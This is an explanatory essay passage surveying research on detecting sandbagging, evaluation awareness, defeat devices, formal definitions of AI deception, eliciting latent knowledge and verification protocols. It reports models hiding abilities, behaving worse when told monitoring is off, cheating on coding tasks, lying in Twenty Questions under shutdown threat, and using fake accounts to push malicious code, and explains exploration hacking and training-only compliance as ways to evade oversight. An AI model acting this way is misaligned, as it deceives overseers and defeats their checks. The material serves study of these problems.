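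Yew was a copy of the honest reference model, padded with layers that did nothing. The blue team therefore had exactly the right model to compare it with, but still put the probability that Yew was sandbagging at 95% because it had expected a model of Yew's apparent size to perform better.

White-box methods were more promising. Linear probes trained to recognise dishonesty gave high readings for Cedar on many tests. But Baobab's and Oak's double negatives also triggered the probes, and the blue team had no way to correct for this. The team therefore gave the probes little weight and missed Cedar in the first round. The probes did not help detect Oak.

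The most effective method was to fine-tune a model on a single correct answer from the test. Cedar then improved so much that the blue team became almost certain it had been hiding ability. The blue team ran out of time before trying this method on Oak, but later analysis showed that it would have raised Oak's hacking score by about 35 percentage points. Training on the other tests exposed Cedar but not Oak, because Oak was hiding only one ability.

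Fine-tuning also improved honest models. Training on one answer raised Baobab's science score by 10 points and the reference model's score on some of the reasoning questions by the same amount. Most models reached nearly 100% at tic-tac-toe because the opponent always played the same way, so a model could copy the demonstrated game. The size of the improvement doesn't measure how much a model was hiding, either. Training raised Oak's hacking score by 35 points, while its secret cue raised it by only 13.

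Taylor and colleagues therefore recommend that, for now, developers fine-tune models on the test tasks to remove any sandbagging, whether or not they can detect it. Removal is easier than detection because a false alarm does little harm. If an honest model improves after this training, the developer has a better estimate of what it can do. AISI's *Auditing games for sandbagging detection*, a summary of the study, argues that detection still matters because a model that hides its ability may be deceptive in other ways. It adds that outside testers don't always have the access needed to train a model.

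The final game included only two sandbagging models, and the red team built both from the same base model, Llama-3.3-70B. Even if the two cases were independent, a method that catches only 22% of sandbagging models would catch both about 5% of the time. A real sandbagging model might also have to reason about when to hold back, which could make it easier to detect or help it resist training.

### Adding noise to the weights

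Tice and colleagues proposed a test in 2024 that doesn't require training on correct answers. The tester adds random noise to a model's weights, measures its score, and repeats this with different amounts of noise. Noise usually lowers an honest model's score. In a sandbagging model, it may disrupt whatever is holding the score down before it destroys the ability, so the score goes up. The *improvement ratio* is the best score with noise divided by the score without it.

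In early experiments, when researchers told the model Phi-3-medium to fail a school science test, its improvement ratio was 10.3, compared with 1.03 when it was trying. The smallest difference was for Llama-3-8B on a test of hazardous knowledge, where the ratio was 1.18 when it was told to fail and 1.07 when it was trying. A simple classifier separated honest from sandbagging models with 96.2% accuracy, including models it had not seen before.

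Most of these models were instructed to fail. The models in the auditing game were not, and Taylor and colleagues found a much weaker effect in them. The improvement ratio averaged 1.094 on tests where the models were hiding ability and 1.038 on tests where they performed well, with spreads of 0.116 and 0.076. If the ratios roughly follow bell curves, the best cut-off would correctly distinguish the two kinds of test less than two thirds of the time. Noise can also help a model that is underperforming but not hiding ability.

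### Training the ability out

The recommendation to remove sandbagging relies on training to bring out whatever a model is hiding. According to the more general "no sandbagging on checkable tasks" hypothesis, if a model can do a task and people can check whether it has done it, they can almost always get the model to do it with existing training methods. The hypothesis excludes models far more capable than people. If it is true, people could find out whether an untrustworthy model can break into a computer system, and could also use the model to find and fix the system's flaws.

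The hypothesis is most plausible when people can demonstrate the task. Training can then push the model towards the right answer even if all its own attempts are bad, and the model already has the necessary knowledge. In the auditing game, one demonstration was enough, but it came from a stronger model. A developer testing its most capable model has no stronger model to provide demonstrations, and people may be unable to write them for the hardest tasks.

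If people can only check the result, they have to use reinforcement learning, which makes successful attempts more common but needs some to start with. Suppose a model holds back so consistently that it succeeds once in a million attempts. In 10,000 attempts, there is a 99% chance that it never succeeds, so the training has nothing to reinforce. Researchers call holding back in this way *exploration hacking*. In an extreme case, copies of a model might share a secret phrase that makes them misbehave. Anyone could check a proposed phrase by showing it to another copy, but if the model almost never produces the phrase, reinforcement learning won't find it.

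Holding back would still be risky for the model, because it may be unable to predict which tasks people can demonstrate. If it fails one of those tasks, they can train it to succeed and may also change whatever led it to hold back. This risk gives the model a reason not to sandbag, but doesn't guarantee that it won't. Taylor and colleagues also warn that a model could perform well whenever it seems to be in training and keep hiding its ability elsewhere.

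The hypothesis also needs a definition of what a model "can do". If this means what the model does after a little fine-tuning, the hypothesis is nearly true by definition. It could instead mean what the model would do after fine-tuning on up to 1,000 good demonstrations, even if nobody is able to write them, or what it would do if success served its own goals. Both of these definitions again depend on a reference that the tester may be unable to run. In practice, training can prove that a model has an ability but not that it lacks one.

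### The same behaviour with and without signs of a test

Testers could instead require that a model's behaviour not depend on signs that it is being tested. Ferrara (2026), in *Defeat Devices in AI Systems*, compares models that break this rule to Volkswagen's diesel cars, whose software recognised the laboratory emissions test and reduced pollution only there. By Ferrara's definition, a model contains a *defeat device* if three conditions hold:

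- Some property of the input differs between tests and ordinary use.
- The model's behaviour depends on that property, and nobody has declared this.
- As a result, the model does better by the test's stated criterion than it would in use.

Sandbagging qualifies because a low score for dangerous ability is what earns approval. A filter that openly refuses suspicious requests does not.

The requirement resembles noninterference, which Joseph Goguen and José Meseguer defined for computer security in 1982. For any sequence of commands w, let purge(w) be the same sequence without the commands of one group of users. Noninterference requires that

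output(w) = output(purge(w)) for every w,

where the output is what the other users see.

In a language model, signs of a test take the place of the purged commands. Let π(y | x, s) be the probability that the model gives answer y to task x, where s is 1 if there are signs of a test and 0 otherwise. The distributions π(· | x, 1) and π(· | x, 0) must be indistinguishable for every task x. This requirement fits the cryptographic template much better than requiring full effort does, because the reference object is the same model without the signs, which a tester can run if they can remove the signs.

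Bounite and Iklassov (2026), in *Attributing Security Outcomes in LLM-Agent Evaluations*, apply the idea to benchmarks of how well AI agents resist attacks. *Decision noninterference* requires that irrelevant details, such as the order in which the software lists an agent's tools, not affect the verdict. For every test case c and any two settings n and n′ of these details, the verdicts y(c, n) and y(c, n′) must have the same distribution. The same kind of comparison applies to whether models recognise tests, which Bounite and Iklassov don't study.

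To show a violation, a tester has to run the same case with two different tool orders. If the system is deterministic, one pair of runs with different verdicts is proof.

If the system is random, the tester has to compare how often each verdict occurs. Suppose an attack succeeds 50% of the time with one tool order and 60% with another. One run with each order will give different verdicts half the time, but so will two runs with the first order. The tester needs nearly 400 runs with each order to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the 5% significance level.

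Average scores can hide many changes in individual results. On one benchmark, changing the random seed that set the tool order changed up to 17% of an agent's verdicts, but the share of successful attacks moved by at most 5 percentage points because changes in opposite directions cancelled out. A tester who compares only a model's average scores with and without signs of a test could miss changes in its behavior for the same reason.

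### Signs that a tester cannot simply remove

Bounite and Iklassov can remove the random seed's influence by ordering the tools independently of it. Nobody has a complete list of the signs that distinguish a test from ordinary use, and a message saying nobody is watching may itself look like part of a test.

*Propensities Please* (Haroen, Lorkowski and colleagues, 2026) demonstrates this problem with models set up to misbehave only when unobserved. The researchers first looked for such behaviour in 13 openly available models, and none showed it reliably. In one experiment, a model played a sales assistant that could hide a company's bad practices from a customer. When a memo in its instructions stated that monitoring was broken, the model hid them in only 11% of runs, and its written reasoning often treated the memo as a possible trap. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on invented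 documents that made the memo more credible, and the rate rose to 90%. Without the memo, fine-tuning changed the rate little.

The difference between the two conditions is therefore only a lower bound on how much a model's behaviour depends on being observed. Haroen and colleagues caution that finding no difference doesn't rule out such dependence. Fine-tuning can also change the behaviour the tester wants to measure. In one set of coding tasks, it increased cheating from 3% to 32% even when the model had been told a monitor was active.

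### Training a model to ignore the signs

Santos-Grueiro (2026), in *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel*, tries to remove the dependence by training. A probe reads the model's last layer and learns to tell whether a cue is present. At the same time, the model learns to do its task while making the probe fail, by minimising

task loss − λ · (probe's loss),

where λ sets how strongly the training discourages information about the cue.

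The experiments used two small language models and three artificial problems: agreeing with a flat-earther, writing insecure code when a date appeared, and revealing a memorised secret in a privileged setting. The training could suppress all three without measurably harming the models' usefulness. But the probe's accuracy did not reliably predict behaviour. In one model, the probe's accuracy fell to chance while the model still agreed with the flat-earther every time, and the agreement stopped only under about twice as much pressure. With insecure code, the behaviour stopped although the probe could still detect the cue. In some runs, a behaviour disappeared and then returned as the pressure increased.

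Santos-Grueiro cautions that a failed probe doesn't show that the information is gone. The probe was a small neural network, and a different one might still find the cue, as attackers sometimes did after concept removal.

This also limits what the accompanying theorem can guarantee. If losses run from 0 to B, the √(2I) bound on differences in behaviour becomes a bound of B√(2I) on the difference between expected losses in tests and in use. Training can't reduce I, because the model's observations contain the same clues whatever it does with them. Training can reduce how much of that information reaches the layer that determines the answer, and a similar bound would apply there. But the failure of one probe doesn't put an upper bound on that amount either.

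### Behaving badly everywhere

The requirement makes test results representative of ordinary use, but it doesn't ensure that the results are good. A model that always writes insecure code satisfies it perfectly. So does a model that hides an ability both in tests and in ordinary use, although later fine-tuning may bring the ability out.

Suppose the total variation distance between a model's behaviour with and without signs of a test is at most 1% on every task. If the model fails 0.1% of its test tasks, it will fail at most 1.1% of the same tasks in use, and if it fails 40% in tests, it will fail at least 39% in use. The requirement still allows bad behaviour that depends on something unrelated to testing, such as a customer's name, and a tester who never uses that name will miss it.

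### Evaluation awareness in 2026

In January 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, examined two early versions of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. According to a passage from the model's system card that Ivanov quotes on the forum LessWrong, Apollo found no egregious misalignment, but the model often stated that it was being tested. Apollo therefore thought it could not learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further experiments.

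A model that doesn't mention a test may still be responding to signs of one. In an alignment audit, Anthropic chose its main examples from transcripts in which the model didn't mention being evaluated, but acknowledged that this selection falls far short of ruling out subtler forms of awareness.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (August 2026) argues that the company's models are unlikely to have strong hidden capabilities. The report acknowledges, among other limitations, that hidden capabilities may be stronger, and evaluation awareness more common, than Anthropic believes.

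The evaluation group METR reviewed the report's argument about misalignment in October. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026), in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, agreed that the risk of catastrophe was probably low, but mainly because the models' abilities were limited. That reason depends on the strength of the evidence that the models aren't hiding abilities. The reviewers called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk. They relied entirely on Anthropic's internal version of the report. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted their review but did neither.

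The same uncertainty makes improvements hard to interpret. XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes an AISI test in which the model used fake accounts to pressure a real developer into approving malicious code. Newer models behaved better, but Anthropic and AISI disagreed about whether this was because of improved training or because the models knew they were being tested. Good results on similar tests would fit either explanation.

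## Whether non-deception can be stated as a comparison

A model that hides its ability from a tester is deceiving the tester, and developers would like a guarantee against all deception. On a standard philosophical definition, to deceive someone is to intentionally cause them to have a false belief that the deceiver does not share. A guarantee will count accidents as deception if it ignores intention, and honest mistakes if it ignores what the speaker believes.

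### A causal definition

In 2023, Francis Rhys Ward and colleagues turned this into a mathematical definition for games between agents. It refers only to how the agents behave, or would behave in other circumstances:

- An agent *believes* a statement if it acts as it would after observing that the statement is true, and would act differently after observing that it is false.
- An agent *intends* to cause an outcome if it would be willing to switch to some alternative policy, should the outcome be guaranteed anyway.
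- A speaker *deceives* a listener about a statement if the speaker intentionally causes the listener's decision, the listener falsely believes the statement, and the speaker does not believe it.

*Experiments with Detecting and Mitigating AI Deception* (Sahbane, Ward and Åslund, 2023) applies the definition to a small war game. A defender has a strong army 90% of the time and a weak one otherwise. It knows which it has and chooses to defend or retreat. An attacker sees only that choice and decides whether to attack. The attacker scores 1 for attacking a weak army or not attacking a strong one. The defender scores 2 if it is not attacked, plus 1 for defending with a strong army or retreating with a weak one.

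The defender does best by always defending, and the attacker by attacking only an army that retreats. When the army is weak, this is deception:

1. The attacker believes that the army is strong. It holds back, as it would after observing a strong army, and it would attack after observing a weak one. The belief is false.
2. The defender intends to prevent the attack. If the attacker were certain to hold back, a weak defender could retreat and score 3 instead of 2, so it would switch to the honest policy.
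3. The defender does not believe that the army is strong, because it would defend whichever kind of army it observed.

By the same test, the defender does not believe that its army is weak either, although it has seen the army's weakness. This is a drawback of defining belief through behaviour alone.

This definition relies on comparisons that a program can run in a small game. Sahbane and colleagues wrote a program that checks a policy in every possible situation and blocks deceptive policies during training. Training with this check found the best honest policy in the war game and in a second game, where a speaker helps a listener bet on a hidden number but occasionally gains more from a wrong bet. They also tried a cruder safeguard that removes the speaker's influence on the listener during training. It worked in the war game, but in the betting game the speaker learned nothing, because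 it could only score by influencing the listener.

These comparisons concern what the same agent would do in other circumstances, not what an ideal agent would do. Nobody can list all the circumstances a language model might meet.

The survey *AI Deception* (Chen, Fang and colleagues, 2025) defines deception without referring to intention. A signal is deceptive under this definition if the receiver forms a belief that conflicts with the sender's, acts reasonably on it, and so benefits or might benefit the sender. This is easier to apply to a language model, whose intentions are hard to establish. Read literally, though, the definition also makes an honest price list deceptive if a customer misreads it and pays too much.

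### Deception and confusion

A system can also fail people by misunderstanding them. *Information-theoretic Distinctions Between Deception and Confusion* (Young, 2025) describes two hypothetical AI gardeners whose owners want natural-looking gardens of native plants. Alpha has come to believe that a beautiful garden has imported tulips planted in hexagons, and says so openly. Beta understands the request but prefers grass because it is easier to maintain. It plants native flowers when the owner visits and replaces them with grass afterwards.

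Let G be the goal the owner intended, A the system's actual goal, B its behaviour, and O whether anyone is watching (1 if so, 0 if not). Confusion means that I(G; A), the information that the intended and actual goals carry about each other, is low. Deception means that behaviour reveals much less about the actual goal when someone is watching:

I(A; B | O = 1) ≪ I(A; B | O = 0).

An aligned system should also satisfy I(B; O | A) ≈ 0, meaning that once we know its goal, we can learn almost nothing from its behaviour about whether anyone was watching. This is the same kind of comparison as requiring a model to behave alike with and without signs of a test. Alpha meets this condition and Beta does not, but a gardener that always lies to its owner would also meet it.

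The formulas also need a range of possible goals. For a single trained system with one fixed goal, there is no uncertainty in A, so every term that measures information about A is zero, whether or not the system is honest. The formulas therefore describe a population of systems, or a tester's uncertainty about a single system.

Even then, the tester sees only behaviour under observation, where the two failures can look alike. Young gives the example of a chatbot that agrees with users' mistakes. It may have learned to value agreement over accuracy, or it may recognise the mistakes but say what earns approval, and a transcript is consistent with either explanation.

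### Three candidate comparisons

Could we instead define non-deception as cryptography defines security, by comparing a model with an ideal? The three candidate definitions below, and any counterexamples without a cited source, are illustrations that don't come from the literature.

The most direct candidate requires the model's answers to be indistinguishable from those of an honest twin, meaning an honest model with the same knowledge. Suppose a model that sells used cars knows that a car passed its inspection in March and that its brakes failed in April. A customer asks whether the car is safe, and the model replies that it passed its inspection in March. If "honest" means never saying anything one believes to be false, the twin could give the same reply, so the model passes. *The formal-logical characterisation of lies, deception, and associated notions* (2016) reviews a definition that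 covers this case, in which a speaker offers evidence it believes and expects the listener to draw a conclusion the speaker does not believe. We could also require the twin to avoid misleading people, but then we would need a definition of non-deception to define the twin.

Comparing a model with an honest twin also gives little protection if the observer cannot check the answers. Suppose a model has the prime factors of n and labels random numbers as squares or non-squares modulo n, where no easy test can classify the numbers. If the problem is as hard as cryptographers believe, a model that always gives the wrong label is computationally indistinguishable from its honest twin to an observer who only watches. An observer who can choose the questions can catch it at once by squaring a random number modulo n and asking about the result.

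A second candidate definition uses simulation, as in zero-knowledge proofs. It requires that a simulator given only the truth could reproduce everything the listener sees. This requirement accepts some deceptive models and rejects some honest ones. A model that answers every yes-or-no question falsely passes, because the simulator can reverse the true answer. Simulation limits how much information a message contains, and answers that are always reversed contain the same information as true ones.

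Meanwhile, an honest mistake fails the requirement. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward et al., 2026) describes a football referee who relies on linesmen who are right 99% of the time. When they wrongly report an offside, the referee repeats their call. The referee is honest, but a simulator given only the fact that the player was onside cannot predict when the linesmen will err. We could give the simulator the referee's beliefs instead of the truth, but it could reverse those too.

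The third candidate requires that a speaker's answers not depend on what it stands to gain. The reference object is the same speaker with different incentives, which makes this a form of noninterference. It is the easiest of the three to test, since an experimenter can often change the incentives. But a speaker whose only aim is to make people believe a falsehood meets the requirement, because it will tell that falsehood regardless of what it is offered. An honest adviser can fail it, because a higher fee may lead the adviser to work harder and find a better answer.

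These candidate definitions compare outputs, while deception depends on what the speaker and the listener believe. A definition could refer to those beliefs directly, but applying it would then require finding out what the model believes.

### Eliciting latent knowledge

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from ARC, studies how to train a model to say what it knows. In its example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. Part of the system predicts what the camera will show after a proposed sequence of actions. People watch the predicted video, and the system carries out the actions whose results look best to them. Some actions might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor would have to take the tampering into account to predict the video correctly, so in some sense it "knows" about tampering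 that the people watching are unaware of.

The natural remedy is to add a *reporter*, a part of the network that uses the predictor's internal state to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still there?" The developers train it on simple cases in which people are sure of the answer. Two quite different reporters do equally well on these:

- The *direct translator* finds the answer in the predictor's internal state and puts it into human terms.
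- The *human simulator* works out what a person would believe after seeing the video and the actions, and says that.

If people are right about every training case, the two reporters give the same answers in training and so have the same loss. They differ only when something happens that people can't detect, which is when the developers need the reporter. Encryption aims to prevent an observer from distinguishing two things. Here the observer is the training process, and the problem is that it can't distinguish the two reporters.

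Predictable mistakes in the training answers make the problem worse, because training then favours the human simulator over the direct translator. Suppose people make such mistakes on 1% of the training videos. The simulator reproduces the mistakes and matches every label, while the direct translator is marked wrong 1% of the time.

More cameras would help with some kinds of tampering. Christiano and colleagues aren't satisfied with adding cameras, because it leaves people in a race against a system that searches for plans to fool them. They instead look for training methods that work in the worst case. One person proposes a method, another describes a possible world in which it fails, and they repeat this until nobody can find a counterexample.

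The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* describes a proposal to reward reporters whose answers vary more with the predictor's internal state. The human simulator might say "The diamond is there" whenever the video looks normal, while the direct translator's answer also depends on hidden facts. The counterexample is a reporter that uses the internal state as a source of random numbers to pick one of the situations a person would consider possible after seeing the video, and then describes that situation. Its answers vary a great deal without revealing any of the hidden facts.

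Friedl and colleagues have since made the difficulty precise. They call an answer truthful if it is correct, and honest if it is the one the agent considers most probable. In suitable environments, the two coincide for a capable enough agent whose observations settle the question, so rewarding true answers looks like a way to get honest ones. They then prove two theorems about evaluators who make mistakes:

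- If the evaluator makes predictable mistakes during training, every agent that remains optimal under all changes of circumstances simulates the evaluator.
- If the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some elsewhere, training may still produce an agent that simulates the evaluator, provided the training has no preference among agents that do equally well.

The last condition is important because real training does favour some solutions that fit the data over others, for example simpler ones, and nobody knows whether it favours the direct translator. The second theorem therefore rules out a guarantee based on feedback about behaviour alone. It doesn't show that training will usually go wrong, and it doesn't rule out methods that examine the model's internal workings. The paper also assumes that the agent and its developers describe the world with the same variables, which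 removes a difficulty that ARC considered central.

*Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (2026) proposes varying the quality of oversight during training and telling the model how good it is each time. Developers would then ask the model in use to answer as if for an ideal evaluator, hoping it will use what it knows to extend the pattern. But they can only train it with evaluators they have, and a direct translator and a simulator of ever more careful humans might still give the same answers at all of those levels.

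### The shortage of known lies

In the chosen-plaintext game, the challenger knows whether the adversary guessed correctly because the challenger tossed the coin. Testing a lie detector likewise requires a supply of statements that somebody knows to be deceptive or honest. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (Smith, Chughtai and Nanda, 2025) argues that researchers don't have one. The paper covers *strategic* deception, in which a system systematically tries to cause a false belief to achieve something, and identifies three ways in which apparent examples can mislead.

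The behaviour may be a reflex. An opossum that plays dead fools predators without planning to, whereas a poker player bluffs because of what the opponent will think. A model fine-tuned to give wrong answers to anyone named Alice is probably more like the opossum. To find out, an experimenter has to change what the listener seems to believe and see whether the model's answers change.

The model may also be playing a part. In one scenario from MASK, a benchmark of honesty, the model is a Secret Service agent guarding a facility under the White House, and the US president asks whether there has been a breach. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave a false assurance, which counts as dishonest on the benchmark, but it also described its own rigid posture and unblinking stare, as if writing fiction. When the researchers asked it who was most likely to write such prompts, it often named AI safety researchers or machine-learning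 engineers. It rarely did so for prompts from real applications.

Finally, a prompt can change what the model believes. When the researchers told Gemini that it was Qwen, another company's model, it kept to this identity so firmly that they think it is better described as mistaken than as lying. In the MASK scenarios, by contrast, the model almost always gave its real identity when told that it could stop role-playing.

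Smith and colleagues consider several ways around these problems. A model's written reasoning sometimes includes an intention to deceive, which gives a clear label, but a detector tested only on such cases may miss deception that the model doesn't write down. Researchers can fine-tune a false belief into a model, but they then have to check that the model holds it, which is the original problem. If they look for any statement the model believes to be false, they don't have to establish intention, but they still have to establish what the model believes. Smith and colleagues claim only that nobody can currently test whether a detector trained on simple lies works on strategic ones, not that it would fail.

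One way to get clearer labels is to look for contradictions. In *Lying to Win* (2026), Marioriyad, Rohban and colleagues had three models play a version of Twenty Questions. The model picks an object from a list of three to five and answers some questions about it. The researchers then copy the conversation once for each object and ask in each copy whether the model picked that object. A model that says no in every copy has contradicted itself, which can only be seen by comparing the copies.

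| What the model was told | GPT-4o | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen-3-235B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only the rules | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| A "yes" to the final question loses the game | 0% | 1.28% | 0.32% |
| Losing also means immediate shutdown | 0% | 26.72% | 42.00% |

Each figure comes from about 300 games, of which 120 used the same list of five planets in different orders. Two of the models answered differently depending on what they stood to lose, so they fail the third candidate definition. It is less clear that they were lying, because the measure counts only the final yes or no and doesn't distinguish a model that denies its choice from one that changes its choice when asked. A model might also treat a threat of shutdown in a guessing game as part of the fiction.

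Shkolnikov (2026), in *From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms*, raises a more basic doubt about whether outputs alone can show deception. A program could toss one coin to decide whether to announce an insider trade and another to decide whether to say it will admit the trade. A quarter of the time it would announce both a trade and a cover-up, but nothing in the program would have chosen the cover-up in order to mislead anyone.

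To see what lies behind real models' answers, Shkolnikov ran four kinds of test on Gemma 4 26B and Qwen 3.6 27B:

- **Was there a secret?** When the instructions told a model to choose an option secretly and reply only "DONE", its later answers about the choice were spread across all ten options. When the conversation already contained a secret choice, the model gave it about 99.9% of the probability. A model that later names a different option may therefore never have chosen one.
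- **Did the model favour the false answer?** Models usually pick words at random according to their scores, so a false answer can come out even when the true one scored higher. Where the sampling settings made this possible, it happened about one time in five.
- **Did it matter whether the listener could be misled?** The model played a trading bot that had used an inside tip, and its manager asked about it. The preference for hiding the tip was 33 percentage points higher in Gemma and 13 points higher in Qwen when the manager did not already know.
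- **Where did the strategy come from?** Telling the model to hide the source raised its preference for doing so by 48 points in Gemma and 24 in Qwen, compared with giving it only a goal and a reason to hide it.

The first result doesn't invalidate the Twenty Questions experiment, because that experiment required the model to write down its chosen object in every reply. The third result is the best evidence of something like deception, because the experiment changed only what the listener knew, and an honest answer to the manager's question would be the same either way. But the effect depended heavily on wording. It was 59 points in Gemma and 25 in Qwen for positively phrased questions, but only 8 and 1 for negatively phrased ones.

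Shkolnikov concludes that none of these experiments shows a model with a deceptive objective of its own. This matters for deciding whether a model is an agent with its own aims, but it matters less to the manager, who is misinformed regardless of whether the objective came from the prompt, the training data or somewhere else.

### Soundness

Cryptography also protects a listener through *soundness*, the requirement, used in zero-knowledge proofs, that a cheating prover rarely convince the verifier of a false statement. Soundness is a property of the verifier's procedure and is defined without reference to the prover's beliefs or intentions, so the verifier doesn't need to know anything about the prover.

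For example, the public key in Goldwasser and Micali's encryption scheme includes a number y that must not be a square modulo n. Suppose the key's owner, who knows the factors of n, wants to convince a user that y is not a square. A standard protocol repeats the following steps:

1. The user picks a random number r and tosses a coin. For heads, the user sends r² mod n, and for tails, yr² mod n.
2. The owner says which it was.
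3. The user rejects the claim if the owner is wrong.

If y is not a square, only r² is a square, so the owner can always tell which message was sent. If y is a square, both messages are random squares with exactly the same distribution, and the owner can only guess. An owner who falsely claims that y is not a square therefore passes 20 rounds with probability 2⁻²⁰, about one in a million. Indistinguishability again protects the honest party, this time because a lying owner can't tell the two messages apart.

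Noga Amit, Shafi Goldwasser, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum have applied this idea to trained models. *Human–LLM Deliberation as Interactive Proof* (Zhang, Foster and Sedoc, 2026) describes these *self-proving models*, which must convince a fixed, human-written verifier that each answer is correct. Soundness holds against every prover, while the model's success in proving its correct answers is measured as an average over typical questions. So a badly trained model may often fail to convince the verifier, but it can't make the verifier accept false answers more often than the soundness bound allows.

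For example, suppose a model claims that the greatest common divisor of 212 and 159 is 53 and adds that 212 − 159 = 53. The verifier checks that 53 divides both numbers and that the subtraction is right. Any common divisor must also divide the difference, so none can be larger than 53. The verifier can therefore confirm the answer without knowing whether the model believes it.

Most questions people ask language models have no such short proof. In *debate*, which Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed in 2018, two models argue for opposite answers before a weaker judge, in the hope that each will expose the other's errors. Zhang and colleagues report that in experiments with human and AI judges, debate led to more accurate verdicts than *consultancy*, in which a single model argues for an answer that is wrong half the time. Some versions of debate have proofs of soundness,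 but these treat the human's occasional judgements as correct by definition, so the guarantee doesn't cover the judge's mistakes.

Zhang and colleagues allow for a person who makes mistakes while checking. Suppose a model claims that a conference schedule has no conflicts. The organiser lists the J requirements the schedule must meet, picks one at random and checks it. If the claim is false, a correctly performed check exposes it with probability at least 1/J. If the organiser performs each check correctly with probability at least c, whatever the model says, a false claim passes one check with probability at most

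q = 1 − c/J.

The organiser keeps a score that starts at 1. Each passed check multiplies it by 1/q, and a failed check ends the review with a rejection. For a false claim, the expected score never rises, so an organiser who accepts only once the score reaches 20 has at most a 5% chance of accepting a false claim, even if the model adapts its answers to earlier questions.

The theorem's guarantee that a perfectly good schedule will be accepted can be very weak. With 100 requirements and c = 0.9, the organiser needs 332 passed checks, so the lower bound on the probability of acceptance is at most 0.9³³², or about 6 × 10⁻¹⁶. The true probability may be far higher, because a botched check can still come out as a pass.

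Stronger checks do much better. To verify a matrix product AB = C, a person can pick a random list r of zeros and ones and compare A(Br) with Cr. This is quicker than multiplying A by B and exposes a wrong product at least half the time. In a worked example with assumed rates of human error, five such checks accept a wrong product at most 3.3% of the time and a correct one at least 91% of the time. Multiplying the matrices directly would catch every wrong product if done without error, but the longer calculation gives the person more chances to make a mistake, which raises the limit on false acceptance to 6.2%.

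The experiments involved only AI models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 defended deliberately wrong answers to 198 difficult science questions, and a smaller model, Claude Haiku 4.5, questioned Sonnet and gave a verdict. Haiku accepted 12 of the wrong answers (6.1%). When Sonnet was also told that the verifier was a smaller model and instructed to keep up a convincing defence, Haiku accepted 18 (9.1%). This difference could easily be due to chance.

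These rates are not soundness bounds, because soundness must hold for every strategy. The rates cover only two sets of instructions for one model, and Haiku performed no checks with a known chance of exposing an error. Its judgement also depended on how hard the questions were. When Sonnet was trying to answer correctly, Haiku accepted 15% of its wrong first answers and 67% of its right ones without change. On Humanity's Last Exam, a harder test, it accepted 32% of the wrong ones and 25% of the right ones, so its approval did not indicate that an answer was correct.

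Soundness treats a sincere error and a lie alike, which suits a listener who only wants to avoid false beliefs. Soundness requires a claim that is definitely true or false and a check that the listener can perform. The question about the diamond has a definite answer, but if the system has tampered with every sensor, people have nothing to check the system's answer against. Zhang and colleagues state that their protocol doesn't elicit latent knowledge.

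Soundness also doesn't stop the used-car model from misleading a customer by proving something true, such as that the car passed its inspection in March. The customer could ask it to prove a stronger claim, that it has listed every fault found since then. If the model left out the faulty brakes, that claim would be false, and a random check against the garage's records might expose the omission. But this only works if the customer thinks to ask and the garage has kept records that the model can't alter.
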